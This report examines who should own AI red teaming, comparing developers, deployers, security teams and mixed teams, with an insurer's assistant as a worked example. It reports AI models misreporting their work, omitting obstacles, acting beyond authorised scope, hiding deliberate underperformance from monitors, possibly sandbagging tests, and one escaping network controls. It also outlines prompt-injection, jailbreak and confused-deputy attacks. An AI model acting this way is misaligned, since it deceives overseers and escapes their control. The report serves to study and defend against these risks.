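# Who should own AI red teaming, and how open-source tools fit into security practice

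## What is AI red teaming, and what does it mean to own it?

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. Testers act as someone who wants the system to fail, or as an ordinary user who stumbles on a failure, and record what happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary similarly defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". NIST adds that testers commonly work under controlled conditions and with the system's developers.

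The 2023 US executive order on AI used the same wording. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that this wording doesn't specify which failures count, who besides the developer takes part, what resources the testers get, or who deals with what they find. Most of the argument over who should own AI red teaming is about these gaps.

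### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators look for weaknesses in classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. The term now has a fairly settled meaning in cybersecurity. NIST defines a red team as an authorised group that imitates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation to show the damage it could do and what works for the defenders.

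Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that could evade older machine-learning classifiers. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the following August the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind a chatbot). Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked whether the contest counted as red teaming, since some experts thought it was closer to stress-testing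 software than to emulating an attack.

The term "AI red teaming" is still loosely defined. Microsoft uses it for probing both security vulnerabilities and other failures, such as harmful content. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports on a December 2024 gathering of testers from universities, government and companies. Most agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, and they also acknowledged that it had no established best practices.

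### The model and the application

A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output. An application is the product people use, which combines a model with the developer's standing instructions to it, input filters, databases, and perhaps permission to send email or run code. The model and the application often have different makers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications, and that each application adds further risks, such as exposing the data it holds.

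So testing the model alone misses some risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the stakes differ when the same LLM is used as a creative-writing assistant and as a summariser of patient records. They also describe a video-processing product whose flaw was in an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, rather than in its model. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the service send requests to internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the team chained several weaknesses to extract private user data. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script.

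Cases like these are the best evidence for the argument in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and that the two communities should merge. An attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. The two literatures hardly overlap. None of 69 papers on cyber red teams reported an attack on an AI component, and none of 99 papers on AI red teams reported exploiting the conventional software around the AI.

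Opponents argue that AI systems are different in kind and need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that following the cybersecurity model would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues seem to be right about applications. Their case is weaker when the harm is to a person's health or judgement, because cyber red teams have traditionally focused on damage to organisations. They concede this, and advise such teams to bring in psychologists, chemists or virologists when the risk requires it.

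### Safety failures, security failures and the threat model

A safety failure is harmful output, such as hate speech, dangerous instructions, or bad advice that someone follows. A security failure lets someone take data or control they should not have, such as by making an AI assistant leak files or misuse the tools it can operate. A CSET article on designing red-team exercises gives one example of each, both from real exercises.

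| | Security: company email assistant | Safety: general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Read, write and send email; see private company data | Talk to users; it has some knowledge of law |
| Who is involved | Attackers who know something about the system | Ordinary users, perhaps with no legal background |
| What goes wrong | It follows hidden instructions and sends company data to the attackers | It gives false legal advice |
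| Damage | Finances, customer data or plans become public, or someone uses them against the company | Users act on the advice, and a court may fine them |
| Possible defence | Ignore malicious prompts in emails; alert staff | Refuse, and point to reputable legal sources |

Each column is a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what effect. That person need not be malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, and how an image generator draws "a secretary" and "a boss" when the prompt doesn't specify gender. They think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. They also advise testers to start from the possible damage and work back to the attacks that could cause it, which keeps the exercise focused on realistic risks.

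Two kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. One image-reading model that Microsoft tested usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, yet often complied when testers laid the same sort of instruction over a picture. Prompt injection, the attack on the email assistant, hides instructions in material that the system reads, so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. It works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel and has no dependable way to tell them apart. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and has a "direct" kind too, in which the user types the overriding instructions.)

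A threat model should be written down before AI red teaming starts because it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harmful output in that setting. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it should give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could persuade an employee to open the door, personnel files are more useful, and a tester carrying lockpicks may only arouse suspicion. A vault that passes the wrong test gives the bank false confidence in its security.

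CSET extends the point to software. Each testing tool has a built-in threat model, meaning the attackers, systems and harms its developers had in mind. A tool that sends prompt injections to the email assistant will reveal little about whether the assistant might destroy company infrastructure during an innocent task, since that failure needs no attacker. A tool's interface also affects who can adapt it. Engineers can modify a code library, but testers who cannot program (often the lawyers, clinicians or linguists whose knowledge the exercise needs) are limited to whatever the developers packaged.

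Any test also needs a judge, which is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. If a team makes 2,000 attempts and the judge counts 40 as successful, the rate is 2%. That figure depends on the choice of attacks and on the judge as much as on the system under test. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Over half of those 18 offered an AI model as judge, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were.

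### How it differs from a penetration test and a benchmark

In a penetration test, assessors try to defeat a system's security features under agreed constraints, according to several definitions in NIST's entry for *penetration testing*. Red teaming uses the same method, but its findings look different when the target is an AI system. Testers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, engineers can usually explain it, and a small code change often fixes it.

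With generative AI, the same input can produce different outputs. Microsoft (2024), announcing its open-source testing tool PyRIT, explained that the model itself varies and the surrounding software may call different plugins, and that slight changes in wording can also change the output. One harmful answer therefore shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Frequency matters because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

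Repairing AI also differs from repairing conventional software. Sinha and colleagues observe that researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Conventional computing has a few incurable flaws, such as the Spectre weakness in modern processors, and engineers manage them by blocking known attacks and layering other defences around the weak part. In AI, such flaws are closer to the norm. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Somebody then has to decide how much remaining weakness is tolerable, which is a product decision that no test can settle.

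A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It makes models easy to compare, but it covers only harms its writers had already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to know whether a new model could run a phone scam, so they jailbroke it, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. They would not have learned this from any existing benchmark. Red-team findings like this can later become benchmark questions, so the two methods complement each other, though red teaming takes far more human effort.

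The tools make the distinction between benchmarking and red teaming less clear. CSET places them on a scale from benchmark-style tools, which run a ready-made set of prompts, to harnesses, which run tests that the testers supply. It puts NVIDIA's garak near the benchmark end and Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, near the harness end. Running a stock set of prompts is useful, but it is essentially benchmarking, even if a company titles the report "red teaming".

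### The five parts of ownership

"Who owns red teaming?" sounds like one question. It covers at least five powers and duties, and different organisations can hold them:

- **Deciding what is tested.** This means choosing the system, the threat model and the point in development at which testing happens.
- **Carrying out the test.** Somebody has to write the attacks, run them and interpret the results.
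- **Deciding on fixes and release.** Whoever holds this power can delay a product, or ship it with a known weakness.
- **Paying.** The bill includes testers' time, computing power and specialist expertise.
- **Publishing the results.** The choice runs from full data to a summary to nothing.

This report uses this division to sort the question, but the field has no agreed scheme for doing so. The division does fit the questions that Feffer and colleagues propose for any exercise, including what the threat model is, who is on the team, what resources the exercise used, who may see the resulting report, and who is in charge of mitigation.

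Companies already split these powers. Microsoft's AI red team looks for risks, while product teams have the resources to develop fixes. At DEF CON in 2023, members of the public tested models supplied by companies but could not change them afterwards. Publication varies most. Among six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, most of them run by AI companies, only three led to public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and only one led to a full public dataset, which contained 38,961 attacks.

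The parts also affect one another. In some of those exercises, testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so the budget in effect limited the scope. Scope also depends on the interests of whoever sets it. CSET found that developers of commercial products may care mainly about false output and banned content, while national-security bodies look for society-wide harm, such as help with biological weapons.

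Each part has four main candidates. Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, train the general models. Deployers put AI products into use, usually on a model that someone else trained. A deployer's security and product teams may both have a claim. Outside testers are contractors, academics, independent researchers and contest volunteers whom neither the developer nor the deployer employs. Industry and civil society disagree about how much of the work these testers should do. Governments can require tests, and some run their own. An organisation can have more than one of these roles. Microsoft, for example, trains the Phi models, sells AI assistants to other companies, and develops PyRIT, which anyone may use to test either.

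## What can only the company that builds the model test?

A model developer can test a model before anyone else has access to it, including parts that customers never see. The developer has the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data, and records of how people used earlier models, and it controls the filters around the finished product. It can also retrain the model or decide not to sell it. Outsiders get any of this only if the developer lets them, which is the best argument for leaving a large part of AI red teaming with developers.

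### What the developer can see and change

Early testing matters because a model can cause trouble before its release, when developers use it for their own work and let it operate software during training. OpenAI added an evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The evaluation covered alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was meant to be offline during training found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Outside testers who get access shortly before launch would have arrived too late to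 help prevent this.

The developer can also test a model with safeguards switched off. A commercial chatbot has several layers of protection, including the model's training to refuse and separate classifiers that block harmful requests or answers. When an attack fails, an outsider often cannot tell which layer stopped it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on testing its July 2026 models, describes running harmful-content tests without the safeguards outside the model to check whether the model met the company's standard on its own.

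OpenAI did the same with a test of whether a model would break rules to finish a task. It took the hardest problems from a hacking evaluation and gave the model a shortcut on each one, which was to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards, the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra tried it in none.

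The developer can also use its record of real conversations to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. A red team that only writes attacks has no comparable way to do this. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5, from users who allowed their data to be used for improving models, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. Software then labelled the new replies for banned content. The simulation predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies, and a rise in banned sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the estimates with that model's actual record. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The labels are less reliable for rare behaviour, and the simulation left out conversations with images.

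Training data is harder to assess from outside. If a test's answers were in the data, a high score may show memory rather than skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A developer can also search its data for test questions or for dangerous material it wants to remove. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's description of the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users, and describes the company's filters in general terms.

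Once testers find a jailbreak, a deployer can add a filter or change its instructions to the model, but the developer can change the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. A developer can also use far more computing to search for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. The search used computing equivalent to running one A100 chip for over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

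### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft is a useful case because it both develops and deploys AI. Its AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing red teams and leaves fixes to product teams. In its filing for the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an OECD-hosted scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, Microsoft calls it a centralised team of professional red teamers that tests the highest-risk systems before release. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that pre-release review and red teaming covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models.

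Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. Some of the products were models that customers use through Microsoft's cloud, and others were assistants, plugins and applications. The news site DIGIT, summarising Microsoft's report, gives 67 operations for 2024. If Microsoft counted both figures in the same way, most of the work was recent. Tests for harmful content have become more common since 2021, and they use categories that the team defines with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Separate partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks.

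The team describes every attack in the same five parts. Suppose a scammer targets an assistant that summarises email:

- **System:** the assistant, including the software around its model.
- **Actor:** the scammer.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the broad stages of the attack, the methods used, and the exact steps needed to repeat it. Here the scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link.
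- **Weakness:** the model is vulnerable to prompt injection.
- **Impact:** the user clicks the link, and loses data or installs malware.

Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, public catalogues of attacks on computer systems and on AI. The scheme also helps assign responsibility, since the party that can fix the weakness may not be the one that can limit the impact. In this example, the developer could train the model to give less weight to instructions in emails, while the maker of the assistant could stop it from displaying unknown links.

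Some of the team's experience supports keeping red teaming close to development. Testers who know what a model can do save effort, because they can skip attacks such as hiding instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, when a small model cannot read it. The larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continually combining attack and defence may work better than a single round of red teaming, because a repair can introduce a new risk. Only a team that can get the model retrained can do this in full.

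Other lessons weaken the case for privileged access. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internals to calculate how to change an input so that the model produces a chosen output. These attacks take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model. In Microsoft's operations, basic techniques often worked as well, and sometimes better. The paper's examples include Crescendo, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Anyone with an account can try something similar, and most real attackers have no reason to use methods that need more computing.

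Even with access to a model, the team had little insight into why a prompt produced harmful output, or into which other prompts would do the same. AI judges worked well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, so the team brought in specialists. When it tested Phi-3.5 in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less training data, and it asks whether open-source projects could recruit testers from more backgrounds.

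The paper is limited evidence about who should own red teaming. Its five case studies identify systems by type rather than by name, and only the one about the video service describes a fix. They show that the team finds real problems, but not how often product teams fixed them or whether a finding ever delayed a launch.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's record in 2026 is better evidence on delays. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for severe risks, defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August, after internal evaluations, that it could not rule this out for its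 Astra model, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with safeguards it judged sufficient.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not get past internal testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and continued with tasks without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes turned to external tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. OpenAI's head of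 safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the choice as a trade-off and said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

This is strong evidence that internal findings can stop a release. OpenAI had a more capable product and a planned date, and it announced the decision just before its annual developer conference. Press accounts attribute the decision to the company's own tests and mention no order from a regulator.

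This is only one case, though, and the timing was unusual. OpenAI had just stopped much of its work on its most capable models because of the 20 September incident, and its agents had broken into outside systems during an evaluation in July. Without those incidents, the same test results might not have stopped a launch. The cost of shelving the release was also limited, since OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

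According to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had named a similar fault in GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show how much of that fault OpenAI repaired and how much it decided to accept.

| Model, 2026 | Adverse findings from OpenAI's own tests | Decision |
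|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | Exceeds the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though rarely | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical cyber capability; can sometimes evade monitoring when told to try | Delayed, then released with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | More deceptive than its predecessor; exceeds its authorised scope | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles; better at evading monitoring in some tests | Released |

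### When the company grades its own product

The case against leaving these decisions to developers is that they have a conflict of interest, because the same company chooses the tests, sets the pass mark, interprets the results and earns money from the launch. The sums are large. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for stock market listings in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some work and Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue. By November, Bloomberg reported, OpenAI had postponed its listing and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

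GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can let its own testers stop a launch. Commercial interest still plausibly affects the many smaller choices, such as which test to run and how to present the result.

Two days after publishing the 56% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the shortcut test, OpenAI used a test of the same kind to promote Astra as its "most aligned model". The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48% and Astra's as still 0%. The figures don't show whether OpenAI had changed the test, the grading or the sample. More importantly, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Mint reported this alongside the news about GPT-6.1. Both results could be right, because the tests put the model in different situations,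 but the launch page included only the favourable one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate sections for alignment tests by two outside evaluators, AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI also volunteered the unwelcome finding that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when instructed to evade them. These disclosures count against the view that internal testing is only for show, although outsiders cannot know what a company has left out.

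Some unwelcome findings are easier to publish than others. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench appeared in OpenAI's safety announcement as evidence of danger, and on the launch page as a reason to buy the model. A company that reports a dangerous capability is also telling customers that its product is powerful. It gets no such benefit from reporting that a model misleads its users, which makes the GPT-6.1 decision more impressive than the Critical rating. (The rating did have a price: OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and warned other users that extra checks might interrupt legitimate tasks.)

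The pass mark is a bigger problem than the choice of tests. OpenAI had a written definition of "Critical" that an outsider with enough access could apply to Astra and perhaps dispute. But the press accounts give no score or threshold for Jain's "bar" for honesty and staying within scope, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed or an easier one. When the simulation for GPT-5.6 predicted 40% more banned sexual content, OpenAI concluded that the model still met its safety bar because the absolute rate was low. That may well be reasonable, but it means the company that profits from the product also decided how much harm to accept.

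An internal team can be wrong for reasons other than financial interest. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the new model recognised some tests and deliberately did worse on them. That is speculation, though OpenAI did report more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. A second tester with different methods would be useful here.

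Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". A private test can help engineers fix a model even if nobody else trusts the result, but it is much less useful for showing customers or the public that the model is safe.

The developer has to do the retraining, and it is the natural party to test checkpoints that are still changing. But it can open much of the rest to outsiders by giving them a version without safeguards or running their tests on its private data. Its access therefore doesn't justify letting it choose every test or be the only judge of the results. The company should keep testing, because its staff know the model best, but its conflict of interest is a good reason to make it write down its pass mark before the results come in.

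## In a company that uses AI, which team should run the tests?

A company that buys a well-tested model still has to do its own testing, because much of what can go wrong depends on how the company deploys it. The developer doesn't know what instructions the company will give the model, which documents the model will read, what software it will operate or who will use it.

Suppose an insurer builds a customer-service assistant on a model bought from a developer. The assistant answers questions by looking up policy documents, some of which come from outside brokers, and it can issue refunds. This design is common. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly for jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge without ever testing how it handles refunds.

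The insurer first writes a system prompt, which gives the model rules on tone, topics and refunds before every conversation. Two rules may conflict, or a persistent customer may persuade the assistant to ignore one. The insurer also connects the model to its files through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to each question and adds them to the text the model reads. If last year's policy is still in the files, the assistant may quote it. If brokers can add documents, an attacker who has broken into a broker's email can too. Givre warns in *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming* that any content from a source the company doesn't control could be used for prompt injection.

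When an assistant can use the refund tool, a bad answer can lose the company money. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), companies that use AI agents have to worry about systems doing the wrong thing as well as saying it. Companies often mistakenly give an assistant more access than the person using it has. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, describes the "confused deputy" attack this allows, in which a user gets the assistant to do something the user has no right to do. For example, a customer who can't open a neighbour's file may be able to get the assistant to read it out.

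The threat model also has to cover all of the insurer's users, including people who have just had a house fire, people who write little English, and a few fraudsters. Companies often leave the infrastructure around the model untested because of the cost, according to Forrester, which sells research and advice on this subject. Its *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price at $25,000 for basic automated work and up to $200,000 for an assessment of everything from the model to the servers.

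Tests need to cover the parts together as well as separately, since parts that are safe on their own can fail in combination. Sinha and colleagues note that good controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts. This helps a deployer such as the insurer, which can't retrain the model but can limit the effects of the model's mistakes.

### The case for the security team

The people who build an AI assistant usually test it too. Givre thinks this is a mistake, mainly because of incentives. AI engineers judge their work by how well the system answers questions or completes tasks, while an adversarial tester has to find out how badly it fails under attack. He argues that companies don't rely on software developers to find the injection flaws in their own code, and shouldn't rely on AI engineers to find the flaws in their own systems.

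He also argues that security staff already know most of what they need. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. A hidden instruction in a broker's document exploits a similar weakness, because the system treats untrusted material as a command. If an attacker can get the assistant to issue a refund, that is a failure of access control. Asking who can add files to the document collection is much like asking who can change a software component the company depends on.

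In Givre's view, security staff need to learn only a few things, and they can learn them without a background in machine learning. They need to understand how a model's input combines instructions, user messages and retrieved text, how retrieval works, and what an assistant's tools allow it to do. They also have to accept that an attack that works four times out of ten still counts as a finding.

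Givre suggests starting with one deployment. The team records the deployment's model, system prompt, document sources and tool permissions, and sets the scope as it would for any other red-team exercise. It then runs garak's ready-made prompt-injection probes for a baseline before writing its own attacks. It classifies the findings with MITRE ATLAS so that managers can see which kinds of attack the test covered.

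The argument about incentives is good, but it shows only that the builders shouldn't be the sole testers. The insurer's claims department didn't build the assistant either, so the argument supports it as much as the security team. The argument about skills does favour the security team, but only when there is an attacker. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage, nobody has attacked it, and experience with SQL injection is of little use. Givre accepts that asking whether a model produces harmful content is meaningful, but says a security evaluation shouldn't start there. That may be right for a security evaluation, but someone still has to test for errors like the one about flood damage.

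Peterson, drawing on a panel of AI security practitioners, disagrees with Givre and says that giving this work to existing security teams is inadequate and potentially dangerous. She recommends a dedicated AI security team made up of security professionals who know AI, data scientists trained in secure development, and people skilled at manipulating models through prompts. She says many successful AI red teamers began as artists or writers. That is plausible for jailbreaks, which often depend on clever use of language.

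Givre's firm, GTK Cyber, sells AI red-teaming courses to security practitioners, so it benefits if they need only a short course. Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which specialises in securing AI models and benefits if companies see this as a separate specialism. Neither author compares the results of different kinds of team. A dedicated team makes sense for a bank with fifty AI products, but an insurer with one AI assistant would struggle to keep it busy.

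### Methods worth inheriting from cybersecurity

Sinha and colleagues focus more on how a company does red teaming than on which department does it. In a position paper, they argue for merging AI and cyber red teaming, but they don't test whether merged teams find more problems. They also describe several habits of cyber red teams that a deployer could adopt whichever team it chose.

Cyber red teams imitate particular attackers. They profile an attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, and update the profiles from system logs and reports of real attacks. AI red teams often skip this. Critics of jailbreak research, for example, complain that researchers rarely consider whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. A fraudster has an obvious reason to attack an insurer's refund tool, but hardly any reason to ask its chatbot how to make explosives. A team that spends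 its week trying to get explosives instructions from the chatbot will produce an alarming report about a minor risk.

Before they start, cyber red teams also agree written rules of engagement with the host, the organisation whose system is under test. The rules set the scope, the threat model, the actions that are off limits, the legal protection for testers, and the deadlines for reporting and fixing problems. When the test is internal, the product team is in effect the host. For the insurer, the rules would cover whether testers may trigger real refunds, whose records they may see, and who receives the report.

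The rules require the host to say what it wants from the exercise and to protect testers who act in good faith. The red team has to keep to the agreed threat model and stay within bounds. When it finds a problem, it has to demonstrate the problem and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host has to work with the team on a remedy. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming often lacks this mutual accountability.

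They also suggest a way to report flaws that nobody can fully repair. They would treat prompt injection as a class of weakness and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. The insurer could then mark "broker's document triggers refund" as fixed while keeping prompt injection on its list of permanent risks. If it had only a single entry for prompt injection, it would have to leave that entry open forever or wrongly mark it closed.

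Sinha and colleagues respond to the objection that cybersecurity imposes the wrong structure on AI testing by arguing that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. This is a reasonable precedent for testing the insurer's refund tool, but a weaker one for testing whether an AI gives bad advice or treats people unfairly.

Sinha and colleagues would call in specialists for such harms only if the goals of the exercise already include those harms. If only security staff write the scope, they may never think of the failures that would require a sociologist.

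### The case for a mixed team

Majumdar and colleagues would involve other specialists while the scope is still open. They see red teaming as a critical exercise in which people ask what they did, or neglected to do, that could cause a failure in the real world. Technical staff can best investigate a model's vulnerabilities. Policy experts can spot conflicts with regulation, ethicists can raise problems with the values built into a system, and domain specialists can judge what would happen to actual users. Managers, lawyers and risk staff can contribute without writing attacks.

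Their version of red teaming starts before the system is built. They divide a system's life into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and propose questions for each. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never do. The insurer might then realise that the assistant could prepare refunds for an employee to approve instead of issuing them itself. That would remove most of the danger from hidden instructions and cost far less than months of testing. During maintenance, the team would look for gradual changes in behaviour, such as worse answers after the insurer rewrites its policies. At retirement, it would ask what happens to customer data in old logs and backups.

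The disadvantage is the size of the job. If red teaming runs from the first planning meeting to the deletion of backups, it overlaps with ordinary risk management, and it's hard to say when it is finished or who is at fault if it misses something. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal involves significant coordination problems and organisational change. They also caution that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. Like Sinha and colleagues, they propose a framework but don't test it.

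The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Sinha and colleagues want outside expertise for social harms, and Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity. The remaining dispute is mostly over who writes the scope of the tests. The case for a mixed group is stronger, since people tend to list the failures they know. That group doesn't need to run every test, though. The security team can plant instructions in a document and trace what the refund software does with them on its own, because that work is specialised.

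### Five ways the insurer's assistant could fail

The table divides the work for the insurer. It is an illustration, and another company might draw the lines differently.

| Failure | Who should test | Who can fix |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's document contains hidden instructions, and the assistant issues a refund | Security team | Product team, by adding a check or staff approval before payment; the model developer can make the model harder to fool |
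| The assistant shows a customer someone else's policy because it can read every record | Security team | IT staff who run the customer database, by limiting each conversation to that customer's records |
| The assistant says a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't | Claims specialists | Product team, by improving the document search or the instructions; the policy department, if the wording is unclear or out of date |
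| The assistant gives refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English | Compliance and complaints staff, with a data analyst | Product team, by replacing the model's discretion with a fixed rule |
| A customer jailbreaks the assistant into helping with a false claim | Model developer for the model; security team for the finished assistant | Model developer, by retraining; product team, by adding a filter |

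The security team would plant several versions of the hidden instructions in test documents and try each one repeatedly. Suppose one version produces a refund in four attempts out of ten. The product team can have ordinary software compare every refund with the customer's payment record and block any that doesn't match, regardless of the model's output. This doesn't require waiting for a model that always resists the instructions. Repeating the same ten attempts would show whether the check works.

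The leaked policy is another example of the confused deputy problem, and the fix lies outside the AI project. The people who run the customer database may not know that a red team is testing the assistant. Unless someone has arranged in advance to involve them, the finding may stay with a product team that can't act on it.

A standard set of jailbreaks would not find the false answer about flood damage. Claims specialists know which exclusions customers misread, and they can tell a slightly imprecise answer from one that would leave a family without cover. They can do this without programming, as long as they have a way to put questions to the assistant and record its answers.

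The unfair refunds are harder to detect because each conversation may look reasonable on its own. Testers would need pairs of requests that describe the same facts, one in fluent English and one in halting English. If the assistant approved 120 of 200 fluent requests but only 90 of the 200 matching ones, the insurer's compliance staff would have to judge whether the gap is acceptable, and the analyst would have to check whether it could be due to chance.

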